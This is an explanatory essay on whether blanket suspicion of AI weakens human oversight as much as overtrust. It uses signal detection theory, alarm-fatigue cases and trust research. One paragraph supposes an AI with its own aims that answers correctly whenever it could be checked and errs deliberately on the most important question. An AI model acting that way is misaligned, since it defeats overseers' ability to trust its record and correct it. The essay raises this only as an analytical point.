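# Does blanket suspicion of AI weaken human oversight as much as overtrust?

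## Human oversight, AI warnings and what blanket suspicion means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system at work and step in when something goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and researchers study it in fields such as medical diagnosis, hiring and air traffic control. People who oversee AI can fail by accepting wrong output, which is usually called overtrust, or by rejecting correct output. A general suspicion of AI might well lead people to reject correct output more often, and if it does, teaching people to be wary of AI has a downside.

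In a hypothetical case, an AI system monitors the instruments at a water-treatment plant. During the night shift, it warns the operator that the chlorine sensor is drifting and now reads too high. Her screen looks normal, but it would look normal even with a faulty sensor, because the controller adds chlorine until the sensor shows the target level. If the sensor reads too high, the water gets too little chlorine. The operator could test the water by hand in five minutes, but she closes the warning because "it is only the AI". The sensor is drifting, and by morning the plant has sent out several hours of under-treated water.

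An AI warning is a message from an AI system that something is wrong. The term does not cover warnings about AI, though hearing many of those may change how an operator treats a message from the system.

### What oversight asks of people

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody holds the job and is trained for it, so a passer-by who spots an error is not overseeing the system. Several people often share the job. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct a single AI-generated report while a developer watches for a slow decline in accuracy and a compliance officer has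 the power to order retraining. Oversight works to the extent that harms become rarer and milder, regardless of how often the overseer overrules the system.

Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person intervenes on the wrong outputs and relies on the right ones, ideally so that person and machine together do better than either would alone.

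Suppose a radiologist has an AI tool that searches head scans for bleeding, but she discards all its findings and reads each scan from scratch. She can still take over when the tool breaks down, provided she believes the message that it has broken down, and she will never pass on one of its false findings. But she cannot benefit when the tool finds a bleed that she missed. Blanket suspicion still allows decent performance on the two easier levels, which may be why it can be mistaken for diligence. Gaube and colleagues also point out that human oversight can itself introduce errors, and overruling a correct finding is one such error.

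The operator at the water plant oversees the AI, but the AI's warnings also help her oversee the plant. Overseers can also use automated warnings to monitor AI, such as software that raises an alert when another AI system's performance goes out of bounds. Anyone who dismisses machine-made warnings on principle therefore loses part of the means of overseeing machines.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that an effective overseer needs access to the relevant facts, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Suspicion could limit her access to the facts by leading her to discard information, or weaken her intentions by leading her to think the job is pointless. These effects are separate, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

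### Trust, reliance and the two ways to get reliance wrong

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". AI researchers still widely use this definition. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's advice or leaving the autopilot on. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also have to depend on a system they think poorly of. So a survey that finds low trust in AI does not show that people ignore it.

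The standard names for the two errors of reliance, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse means relying too much on automation, and disuse means neglecting it. Applied to single pieces of AI advice, over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right, as the operator at the water plant did. Lee and See give an older example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefit of having them.

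Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Research on it is still new. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 experiments since 2018 that met their criteria and measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty of those tested novices, so applying the findings to trained overseers requires some caution.

Lowering people's trust is a poor remedy for over-reliance, as Peters and Visser (2023) explain in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*. It reduces reliance on good and bad advice alike, whereas correcting overtrust would mean withholding reliance if, and only if, relying would be a mistake. In terms of signal detection theory, general suspicion may shift a person's threshold for judging an output faulty without changing their discernment, the ability to tell correct output from incorrect.

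### Trusting and distrusting the same system

Peters and Visser propose that we stop treating distrust as just a lack of trust, an idea that comes from organisational psychology. *Models of interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) describes an older view, which puts trust and distrust at opposite ends of one line, and a two-dimensional view, which treats them as separate. On the two-dimensional view, trust is a confident expectation of good conduct and distrust a confident expectation of bad conduct, and a person can have plenty of both or little of either. Low trust looks like hesitancy, while high distrust looks like fear, scepticism and vigilance. One of their examples of high trust together with high distrust is the Italian political journalist, who depends on politicians for information and verifies it before publication. Somebody who drafts letters with a chatbot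 every day and checks every fact in them is in much the same position. Whether that person trusts the chatbot depends on the task, since Lewicki and colleagues think the proper response to a question about trust is to ask "to do what?"

The evidence that trust and distrust are two separate attitudes is only suggestive. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 US residents videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly, and had them fill in the trust questionnaire most used in research on human-AI interaction. Its designers had concluded that it measured one thing, but a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single-factor model (.952 against .887 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit). On another common index, though, even the better model fell well short of the usual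 standard. The two scores also correlated at −.70, so people who scored high on one mostly scored low on the other. In addition, the distrust items are the negatively worded ones, and answers to such items tend to correlate with each other for reasons that have little to do with the subject. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports that people's trust in outgroups correlated with their trust in AI but not with how risky they thought AI was, which also hints at two attitudes.

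*Trust and distrust*, by Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill, tested more directly whether the two can coexist. The researchers asked 56 employees of two British local authorities to sort cards naming feelings about changes at work, then interviewed them about their choices. They found little support for the idea that one person holds trust and distrust at once, though the interviews did suggest that the two involve different expectations. The study examined feelings about an employer, and feelings about a machine may behave differently. The paper also reports an objection from the organisational researchers Schoorman and colleagues, who hold that trust is specific to a domain. On this view, someone can trust a colleague to produce excellent research but dread letting her present it to senior executives, and explaining this doesn't require treating distrust as a separate dimension. Schoorman and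 colleagues doubt that anyone can sustain both trust and distrust towards a person in general.

This dispute matters less for oversight than it might seem. Whether the chatbot user has two attitudes or one attitude per task, she can use the tool while watching it, so long as her distrust is directed at something specific.

### What counts as blanket suspicion

Blanket suspicion is equal distrust of all AI output, regardless of the system, the claim or the evidence offered. Lee and See distinguish between how well trust matches a system's capability (calibration), how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability (resolution) and whether it attaches to particular functions (specificity). Blanket suspicion is low trust with almost no resolution or specificity. A person with blanket suspicion would give the same low trust to three systems that are right 60, 80 and 99 per cent of the time.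 That level of trust may be about right for the least reliable system, but calibrated trust would rise with each system's reliability on the matter at hand.

With small changes, the water plant example would no longer be one of blanket suspicion. If the operator had doubted the message and done the hand test, she would have been scrutinizing a particular output, and she would have found the fault. If the same system had raised six false sensor alarms that week, her distrust would have rested on experience. It might still have led her to the wrong decision, but it would have been limited to this system and this kind of warning, and a long run of accurate warnings ought to restore her trust. If the AI's supplier had also sold replacement sensors, she would have had a reason to doubt the AI's warnings about sensors, but much less reason to doubt its warnings about leaks.

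Distrust of the company behind a system is often reasonable, and accuracy tests can't resolve it. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a health insurer that uses AI to score people's risk of future illness, then raises premiums or declines cover. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer may have good grounds to distrust the score because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate the risk. They call justified caution about particular uses healthy distrust, and say that distrusting everything at once isn't feasible in practice. According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), people trust the makers of AI even less than they trust AI. Distrust of a company becomes blanket suspicion only when it spreads to outputs in which the company has no stake.

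What a person suspects also matters. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, sorts distrust into seven kinds, including unreliability, incompetence, opaqueness, deception and malevolence. Someone who thinks an AI is unreliable should change her mind after enough correct warnings, but someone who fears that it is manipulating her may not, since a competent manipulator would also be right most of the time. Fear of manipulation is therefore a likely source of suspicion that no track record can change, and it is harder to dismiss as a mistake.

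The definition is harder to apply to a clinician who checks every AI output but acts on the good ones. She looks like a blanket sceptic, but her verdicts follow the evidence, so she does not meet the definition. Her checking may still delay treatment, for example when the tool flags a bleed in the brain and she spends minutes confirming it. Her attitude becomes clear when she cannot check, because there is no time or because the AI has picked up a pattern that no human reader can see. Weighing the tool's record on such cases would show that she had been scrutinising outputs all along, whereas routinely dismissing the warning would show a blanket scepticism that easy checking had hidden.

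The other is a citizen who refuses all AI advice. She may not fit the definition, because suspicion is an attitude and her behaviour could have other causes. She may think the advice quite accurate but want to keep her skills sharp or her data private. One could find out by offering her the same claims, with the same supporting evidence, from a human source. If she accepts them from the person but rejects them from the machine however strong the evidence, she is refusing out of suspicion.

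She is not an overseer, either. The AI Act does not require private end users to conduct oversight, as Langer and colleagues record, so her refusal cannot be a failure of oversight in the strict sense. It can still hurt her if the flood warning she refuses is correct. It also leaves one fewer person to take part in what Motahhare Eslami, a speaker at the same seminar, called everyday oversight, in which ordinary users investigate and call out the failures of algorithms.

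Large surveys measure the public's general mood about AI rather than blanket suspicion. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent said they were more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A person can hold that fear and still leave the building when an AI-run smoke detector goes off. The surveys show how many people might be open to blanket suspicion, but they don't measure how those people would respond to a correct warning.

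### Three claims to test

The view that blanket suspicion weakens oversight as much as overtrust does combines three claims: that suspicion does some damage, that the damage is large, and that it is as large as the damage from overtrust. The evidence could support one of these and contradict another.

1. Suspicion makes people discount correct AI warnings, giving them less weight than the system's accuracy warrants. There is some reason to expect this. Paaßen and colleagues cite the psychologist Mayo, who calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword": it makes people more sensitive to disinformation and also pushes them towards disbelieving correct information. But that work concerns misinformation, and a control room with instruments to consult is a different setting.

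2. Suspicion makes people disengage from oversight, so that they monitor less or stop intervening. Theory points both ways here. Lewicki and colleagues expect people with low trust and high distrust to avoid depending on the other party, but to put considerable resources into monitoring when they cannot avoid it. An operator on shift can hardly walk away and might watch the system harder. A member of the public can simply stop paying attention.

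3. The resulting harm is comparable to the harm from overtrust. Lee and See's examples seem to tell against this, since overtrust ran a ship aground and distrust cost some paper mills part of the benefit of their controllers. The comparison changes when the rejected output is a warning, because under-reliance can then end in the same accident as over-reliance. The operator at the water plant made both errors at once: she dismissed a correct AI and believed a faulty sensor. Whether the harms are comparable across many such nights depends on how often each error occurs and what is at stake when it does.

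## How to compare the cost of suspicion with the cost of overtrust

An overseer who grows warier will usually miss fewer of an AI's faults but reject more of its sound output. To compare these harms, we have to count both kinds of error for the same person. We can do this with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people distinguish signal from noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors. They count unfair outputs as errors too, although somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness.

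The signal is a faulty output, and the overseer responds by overriding the AI. Overriding a faulty output is a hit, and letting one through is a miss, which is over-reliance. Overriding a sound output is a false alarm, which is under-reliance. "False alarm" here means the overseer's mistake, not a false warning from the AI.

### Discernment and threshold

Suppose we can score how wrong each output looks to the overseer. Faulty outputs score higher on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. In the theory, each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Discernment, d′, is the distance between the two peaks. The overseer overrides any output that scores above a threshold, c, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A suspicious overseer has a negative c, so she overrides even some outputs that look more sound than faulty.

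Two formulas follow, in which Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x:

- hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Take 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and three overseers who all have a d′ of 1.5.

| Overseer | c | Faults caught (of 100) | Sound outputs rejected (of 900) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | −1 | 96 | 539 | 543 |
| Neutral | 0 | 77 | 204 | 227 |
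| Trusting | +1 | 40 | 36 | 96 |

The suspicious overseer misses only 4 faults, but she also rejects 60 per cent of the AI's sound work and is no better than her colleagues at telling good output from bad. A manager who looked only at missed faults would overrate her. An overseer with a d′ of 2.5 and a neutral threshold would catch 89 faults and reject 95 sound outputs, which is better on both counts than the neutral overseer in the table. Moving the threshold can't achieve this, because it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

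Which of the three overseers does best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed fault and a wrong rejection are equally harmful, the trusting overseer easily does best. The suspicious overseer catches 56 more faults than the trusting one but also rejects 503 more sound outputs, so she does better than the trusting one only if a missed fault is more than about nine times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

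*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best threshold depends on the payoffs. The best threshold is ln(r/k)/d′, where r is the number of sound outputs for every faulty one (9 here) and k is how many times worse a missed fault is than a wrong rejection. The trusting overseer's threshold is best when k is about 2, the neutral overseer's when k is 9, and the suspicious overseer's when k is about 40.

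So a low threshold can be right. If an AI clears luggage at an airport, one missed weapon is surely worse than 40 needless searches. Blanket suspicion is a mistake because it keeps the same threshold when the fault rate or the harm from each kind of error changes. If only one output in 1,000 were faulty, a threshold of −1 would be ideal only if a missed fault were about 4,500 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

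Researchers can run the formulas backwards to estimate discernment and threshold from observed behaviour. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)], where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate and Z is the inverse of Φ. They had 290 people judge whether sets of words contained a given theme. Recommendations from an AI lowered people's threshold for saying yes, yet accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. (The signal was the theme rather than a faulty output, so the threshold in their experiment is not a measure of suspicion.)

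In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of growing suspicion, although their overseers were language models rather than people. Five models judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had checked its work. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39 per cent with no account to 60 per cent with a detailed one. Discernment hardly changed, and accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent. Chen and colleagues calculate that the extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

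That figure comes from an easy test. The review that exposed the error was always on screen, so the models caught nearly every error from the start, and more suspicion could not help much. The ratio could be quite different with well-hidden errors. Two of the five models also barely changed their threshold.

### When suspicion costs as much as overtrust

The simplest comparison is between an overseer who always defers to the AI and one who always ignores it. Suppose the AI and the overseer answer the same yes/no questions, the AI is right with probability a and the overseer with probability h, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. An ideal overseer would always know which, so she would be wrong only when both answers were wrong.

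Someone who always defers to the AI does worse than the ideal when the AI is wrong and her own answer was right, which happens with probability (1 − a)h. Someone who always ignores the AI does worse than the ideal when the AI is right and she is wrong, which happens with probability a(1 − h). The second probability minus the first is a − h, so if both errors are equally harmful, blanket suspicion does as much damage as complete overtrust only when the human and the AI are equally accurate.

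With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time and a human who is right 75 per cent of the time, 1,000 questions divide up like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 675 | 75 |
| Human wrong | 225 | 25 |

Always deferring to the AI loses the 75 questions (7.5 per cent) that only the human gets right, while always ignoring it loses the 225 (22.5 per cent) that only the AI gets right. Blanket suspicion is therefore the better policy only if accepting an AI error does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. In general, this threshold is the AI's odds of being right divided by the human's, here 9 to 1 divided by 3 to 1.

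The break-even figure depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. Compared with the same human, an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time has a figure of about 0.8, so ignoring the AI is better if the two costs are equal. If an upgrade makes the AI right 99 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 33. An overseer who was sensibly suspicious before the upgrade is making a serious mistake if they stay just as suspicious after it.

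Real overseers fall between the two extremes. If an overseer sides with the AI in a random half of all disagreements, she loses 15 per cent, halfway between the two losses. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that when nobody can detect the AI's errors, the best policy is to always follow whichever party is more accurate. To do better, an overseer must be able to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

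In practice, poor discernment about which of an AI's answers to accept can do far more harm than accepting too many or too few. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the two losses separately. It calculates the score of a rational decision-maker who must accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real participants did, but who can pick the best cases in which to accept it. The gap between her score and the best possible score is the loss from relying too much or too little, and the gap between her score and the participants' is the loss from poor discernment. The paper applies this method to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. The participants over-relied on the AI, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting its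 answers on the wrong questions, which general suspicion would not have fixed.

The break-even figure also assumes that we know which error is worse, and that depends on whether the AI gives an all-clear or a warning. Wrongly accepting an all-clear may lead to disaster, while wrongly rejecting one leads only to a needless check. With a warning, wrongly rejecting it is the error that may lead to disaster. At the water plant, for example, checking a false warning would have taken the operator only five minutes. Concern for safety should therefore make her slow to accept an all-clear and quick to check a warning, though less quick if faults are so rare that most warnings are false. Blanket suspicion makes her doubt warnings as well as all-clears.

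She also has her own evidence, and the signal she is looking for here is a fault in the plant rather than in the AI's output. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best policy is to use two thresholds, so that she needs less evidence to conclude that something is wrong when the system has raised an alert and more when it has not. Ignoring the system means using the same threshold in both cases.

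People tend to shift their threshold in the right direction, but not far enough. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes an early experiment in which people listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue and seemed to give the cue too little weight. People working without an aid also adjust too little to the payoffs and to how common the signal is. This complicates the case against suspicion, because an operator who underweights an AI warning may be slow to adjust rather than suspicious.

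### What happens when the assumptions fail

The human and the AI may well make the same mistakes, for example because both find the same scans hard to read. Suppose both are wrong on 50 of the 1,000 questions rather than 25. Always deferring then loses 50 questions and always ignoring the AI loses 200, so the break-even figure rises from 3 to 4. If the human were wrong every time the AI was, deferring would lose nothing, because she could never have corrected it. If they were never wrong together, the losses would be 100 and 250, and the break-even figure would be 2.5. Correlated errors make the human less useful as a safeguard, and for these accuracies they mostly strengthen the case against blanket suspicion.

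A rare catastrophe can outweigh many ordinary errors. Suppose that 74 of the 75 wrongly accepted AI errors and all 225 wrongly rejected correct answers do one unit of harm each, while the remaining accepted error is catastrophic. Blanket suspicion is then the better policy if the catastrophe does more than 151 units of harm. A single error in aviation or medicine could easily be that bad, so the AI being right 90 per cent of the time is not enough to rule out blanket suspicion.

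But rejecting a correct answer can also lead to disaster. Suppose one of the 225 correct answers that the suspicious overseer ignores would have prevented a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, and one of the 75 errors that the trusting overseer accepts causes a disaster of the same size. The totals are then 1,224 and 1,074, which are roughly equal even though the AI is much more accurate than the human. This is probably the most realistic way for the harms to be equal, but it requires disasters to be about as frequent on each side. If every wrong rejection or acceptance carried the same small risk of disaster, the ratio would return to three to one. And an overseer who can tell which outputs could lead to disaster doesn't need blanket suspicion, because she can set a low threshold for those and a higher one for the rest.

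The derivation assumes that the AI is right with probability a on every question, so it fails if the AI chooses when to err. An AI with its own aims could answer correctly whenever the overseer was able to check, then give a wrong answer on the question that mattered most. She could not predict that error from its past accuracy. Someone who always ignores the AI is right with probability h whatever the AI does, but someone who always defers has no such guarantee.

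That is an advantage of blanket suspicion, but suspicion also lowers accuracy on all the ordinary questions by a − h. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely such an AI is and how much harm it could do. The problem is older than AI. As Schemmer and colleagues note, a financial adviser who earns a bonus on certain products wants clients to accept the advice and has no interest in helping them tell good advice from bad.

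### Measuring appropriate reliance

Experimenters often report how frequently people accept an AI's recommendations, but this rate is a poor measure of how well they do. In an example from Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, an AI answers 7 out of 10 yes/no questions correctly, and a person accepts 7 of its answers. She gets all 10 questions right if she accepts the 7 correct answers, but only 4 right if the 3 answers she rejects are all correct.

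Calibrated trust can't simply mean accepting an AI's output as often as it is right, although *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists accepting it more often than that as one of several definitions of excessive reliance. Someone who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones would do worse by following that rule than by accepting everything. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and she accepts a random 90 per cent of its answers, she will be right 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) instead of 90 per cent. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that for such a person, accuracy rises in a straight line with the acceptance rate, provided the AI does better than chance.

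A very low acceptance rate is still informative, however. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, anyone who accepts fewer than 80 per cent of its answers will do worse than the AI alone, no matter how good her discernment. Out of 1,000 answers she would reject more than 200, of which at most 100 can be wrong, so she would introduce more errors than she removed. If the outputs in the first table were answers to yes/no questions, the suspicious overseer would accept only 365 of them and the neutral one 719, so both would do worse than the AI alone. The trusting overseer would accept 924 and get 904 right, only four more than if she had never overridden the AI.

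Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of measures that record both errors. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Questions on which the first answer and the advice agree are left aside, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person is relying on. The rest yield two shares:

- Relative AI reliance: of the questions that the person first got wrong and the AI got right, the share on which she switches to the AI's answer.
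- Relative self-reliance: of the questions that the person first got right and the AI got wrong, the share on which she keeps her own answer.

A perfect overseer scores 100 per cent on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Someone who ignores all AI advice scores 0 on AI reliance and 100 on self-reliance, and someone who always defers to the AI scores the reverse.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted this way and ten used an older approach that includes cases where the person and the AI agree. If both make the same mistake and the person sticks to it, the older approach counts this as over-reliance, although she might have made the mistake without any AI. Rates of over-reliance from the two groups of experiments are therefore not comparable.

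Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer 29.6 per cent of the time when it was right (relative AI reliance) and 28.1 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so relative self-reliance was 71.9 per cent. In signal detection terms, the group averages give a d′ of about 0.04 and a c of about −0.56. The participants were mostly reluctant to change their minds, which explains the high self-reliance better than the paper's interpretation that they could recognise wrong advice.

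The participants' reluctance did them little harm, because the researchers had picked reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and the participants' own first answers were right slightly more than half the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9 per cent and self-reliance hardly changed. This raises d′ to about 0.23, which is still poor but means that participants got better at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to accept advice.

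*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which an overall score improved without any sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another, but they increased people's willingness to follow the AI by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong.

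## How false alarms lead people to ignore or switch off warnings

An operator who dismisses a correct warning may simply have heard too many false ones. Such distrust comes from experience with one system, so it is not blanket suspicion. It does supply much of the evidence that distrust can make people miss real danger, because researchers have studied it for decades, mostly with alarms far simpler than today's AI. ("False alarm" now has its everyday meaning, a system's warning when nothing is wrong, rather than an overseer's mistake.)

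### Alarms that people silence

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley. Alarm designers have to trade false alarms against missed events, and they often do this without considering how rare the event is. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "automation abuse", in which designers automate a job and managers install the system without enough thought for the people who will work with it. Abuse can lead to disuse, so an operator who ignores an alarm may be reacting to an earlier mistake by a designer or manager.

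The simplest response to false alarms is to turn the alarm off. Air traffic controllers on Guam had a system to alert them when an aircraft flew too low. It gave so many needless alerts that the US Federal Aviation Administration blocked it within 54 nautical miles of the radar, which was nearly all of the area it covered. In August 1997, a Korean Air jet descended too early on its approach and hit a hill about three miles from the runway, killing 228 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (2000) mainly blamed the crew but listed the block as a contributing cause. Without it, the controllers would have received an alert about a minute before the impact.

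In 2010, an explosion killed 11 people on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The rig's gas detectors could have set off the general alarm automatically, but that function was switched off. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

In both cases, the people in charge had cut off a whole stream of warnings in advance, rather than hearing a true warning and disbelieving it. They did not need a low opinion of automation in general to do this. The accidents show how much harm a missing warning can do, but they are weaker evidence about how an individual's distrust works.

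### Why good detectors give mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 cases, of which 1 per cent are faulty. It catches 95 per cent of the faults and wrongly raises an alarm on 5 per cent of the healthy cases. It therefore gives 95 real alarms (out of 100 faults) and 495 false ones (out of 9,900 healthy cases), so only 95 of its 590 alarms are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

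P(fault given alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The detector's d′ is about 3.3, more than twice the 1.5 of the suspicious, neutral and trusting overseers. Faults are so rare that 84 per cent of its alarms are still false, which might lead an operator to conclude that the detector is poor. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where crashes are so uncommon that even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate will usually sound when no crash is coming.

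As the plant gets safer, a smaller share of its alarms are real. If better maintenance halves the number of faults, that share falls from 16 to about 9 per cent, even though the detector hasn't changed. If an AI system improved, an AI monitor watching it would have the same problem.

Designers can make the detector less sensitive by raising its threshold. If it gives false alarms on only 1 per cent of healthy cases, 46 per cent of its alarms will be real, but it will catch only 83 of the 100 faults instead of 95. This may still be worthwhile if it keeps people responding to the alarms. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) cites an analysis by Sorkin and Woods which found that the best setting for an alarm on its own was not the best setting for the alarm and its operator together. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that, in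 the same analysis, the alarm and operator together may do better than an unaided human only when the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low.

An alarm that is right only 16 per cent of the time can still be worth checking. Checking all 590 alarms finds 95 faults, or one fault for every 6.2 checks, so checking is worthwhile if missing a fault is worse than doing 6.2 checks. At the water plant, where a hand test takes five minutes, those checks take about half an hour of the operator's time, which is surely better than several hours of under-treated water.

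### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An alarm gives information when it is silent as well as when it sounds. In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer therefore distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing while it is silent. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, since "reliance on AI" usually covers both.

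A detector's alarms and its silence deserve different amounts of trust. The detector in the example stays silent on 9,410 cases, and only 5 of them are faulty, so its silence is right 99.95 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated operator would treat an alarm as a reason to check and silence as strong evidence that the case is not faulty. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance with alarms, and missed events should reduce only reliance on silence.

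In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students perform a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated diagnostic aid, which could be prone to false alarms or to misses. As expected, misses seemed to affect only the students' reliance on the aid's silence, but false alarms reduced both that reliance and their response to its alarms. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did.

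So people who lose faith in a system's alarms may also stop assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds, and begin to watch the raw data themselves. That might be good oversight for somebody with nothing else to do, but the students had a second task, as most operators do.

### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory and in the field

People tend to ignore alarms that have often been wrong, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995) by interrupting people with alarms while they were busy with another task. About nine in ten participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were right, so they would answer about half the alarms from a system that was right half the time. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

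Matching, or answering alarms only as often as they prove correct, is a poor policy when all alarms look alike. With the detector whose alarms were correct 16 per cent of the time, a person who answered a random 16 per cent of them would make about 95 checks and find only 15 of the 95 faults that the detector had caught. Because every alarm was equally likely to be real, if one was worth checking, all 590 were. Matching makes more sense when alarms differ visibly, as with the traffic-light alerts that an AI tool gives clinicians in Nairobi, because people can then choose which to answer.

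People who match how often they respond to how often the alarm is right are not blanket sceptics, since they would respond more often to a better alarm. Information can also change this kind of distrust. Dzindolet and colleagues report that Bliss and others weakened the cry-wolf effect by telling people how trustworthy the alarm was.

The effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts warning working controllers that two aircraft were on course to come too close, of which 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. Often they had seen the conflict coming and redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

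The controllers could see the same conflict on their radar screen, so they could judge for themselves which alerts mattered. The operator at the water plant can't check alarms this way, because her screen looks normal whether or not the sensor is drifting. False alarms probably do the most harm when the alarm is the only evidence people have.

Research on tornado warnings is divided. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio went with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether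 they took protective action. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to their own county's record, so a bad record was unlikely to put them off. Still, the survey relied on what people said they did, while Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so the effect may be real in some places.

### AI-written bug reports

Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, now face a similar problem with AI. Each bug report is a warning about a fault in their code, and AI has made such reports very easy to produce. The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data that has more than 20 billion installations. The project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019, and by July 2025 it had found 81 genuine flaws this way.

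In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained that about 20 per cent of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only about 5 per cent had described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, which works out at about 30 to 240 hours of work per genuine vulnerability.

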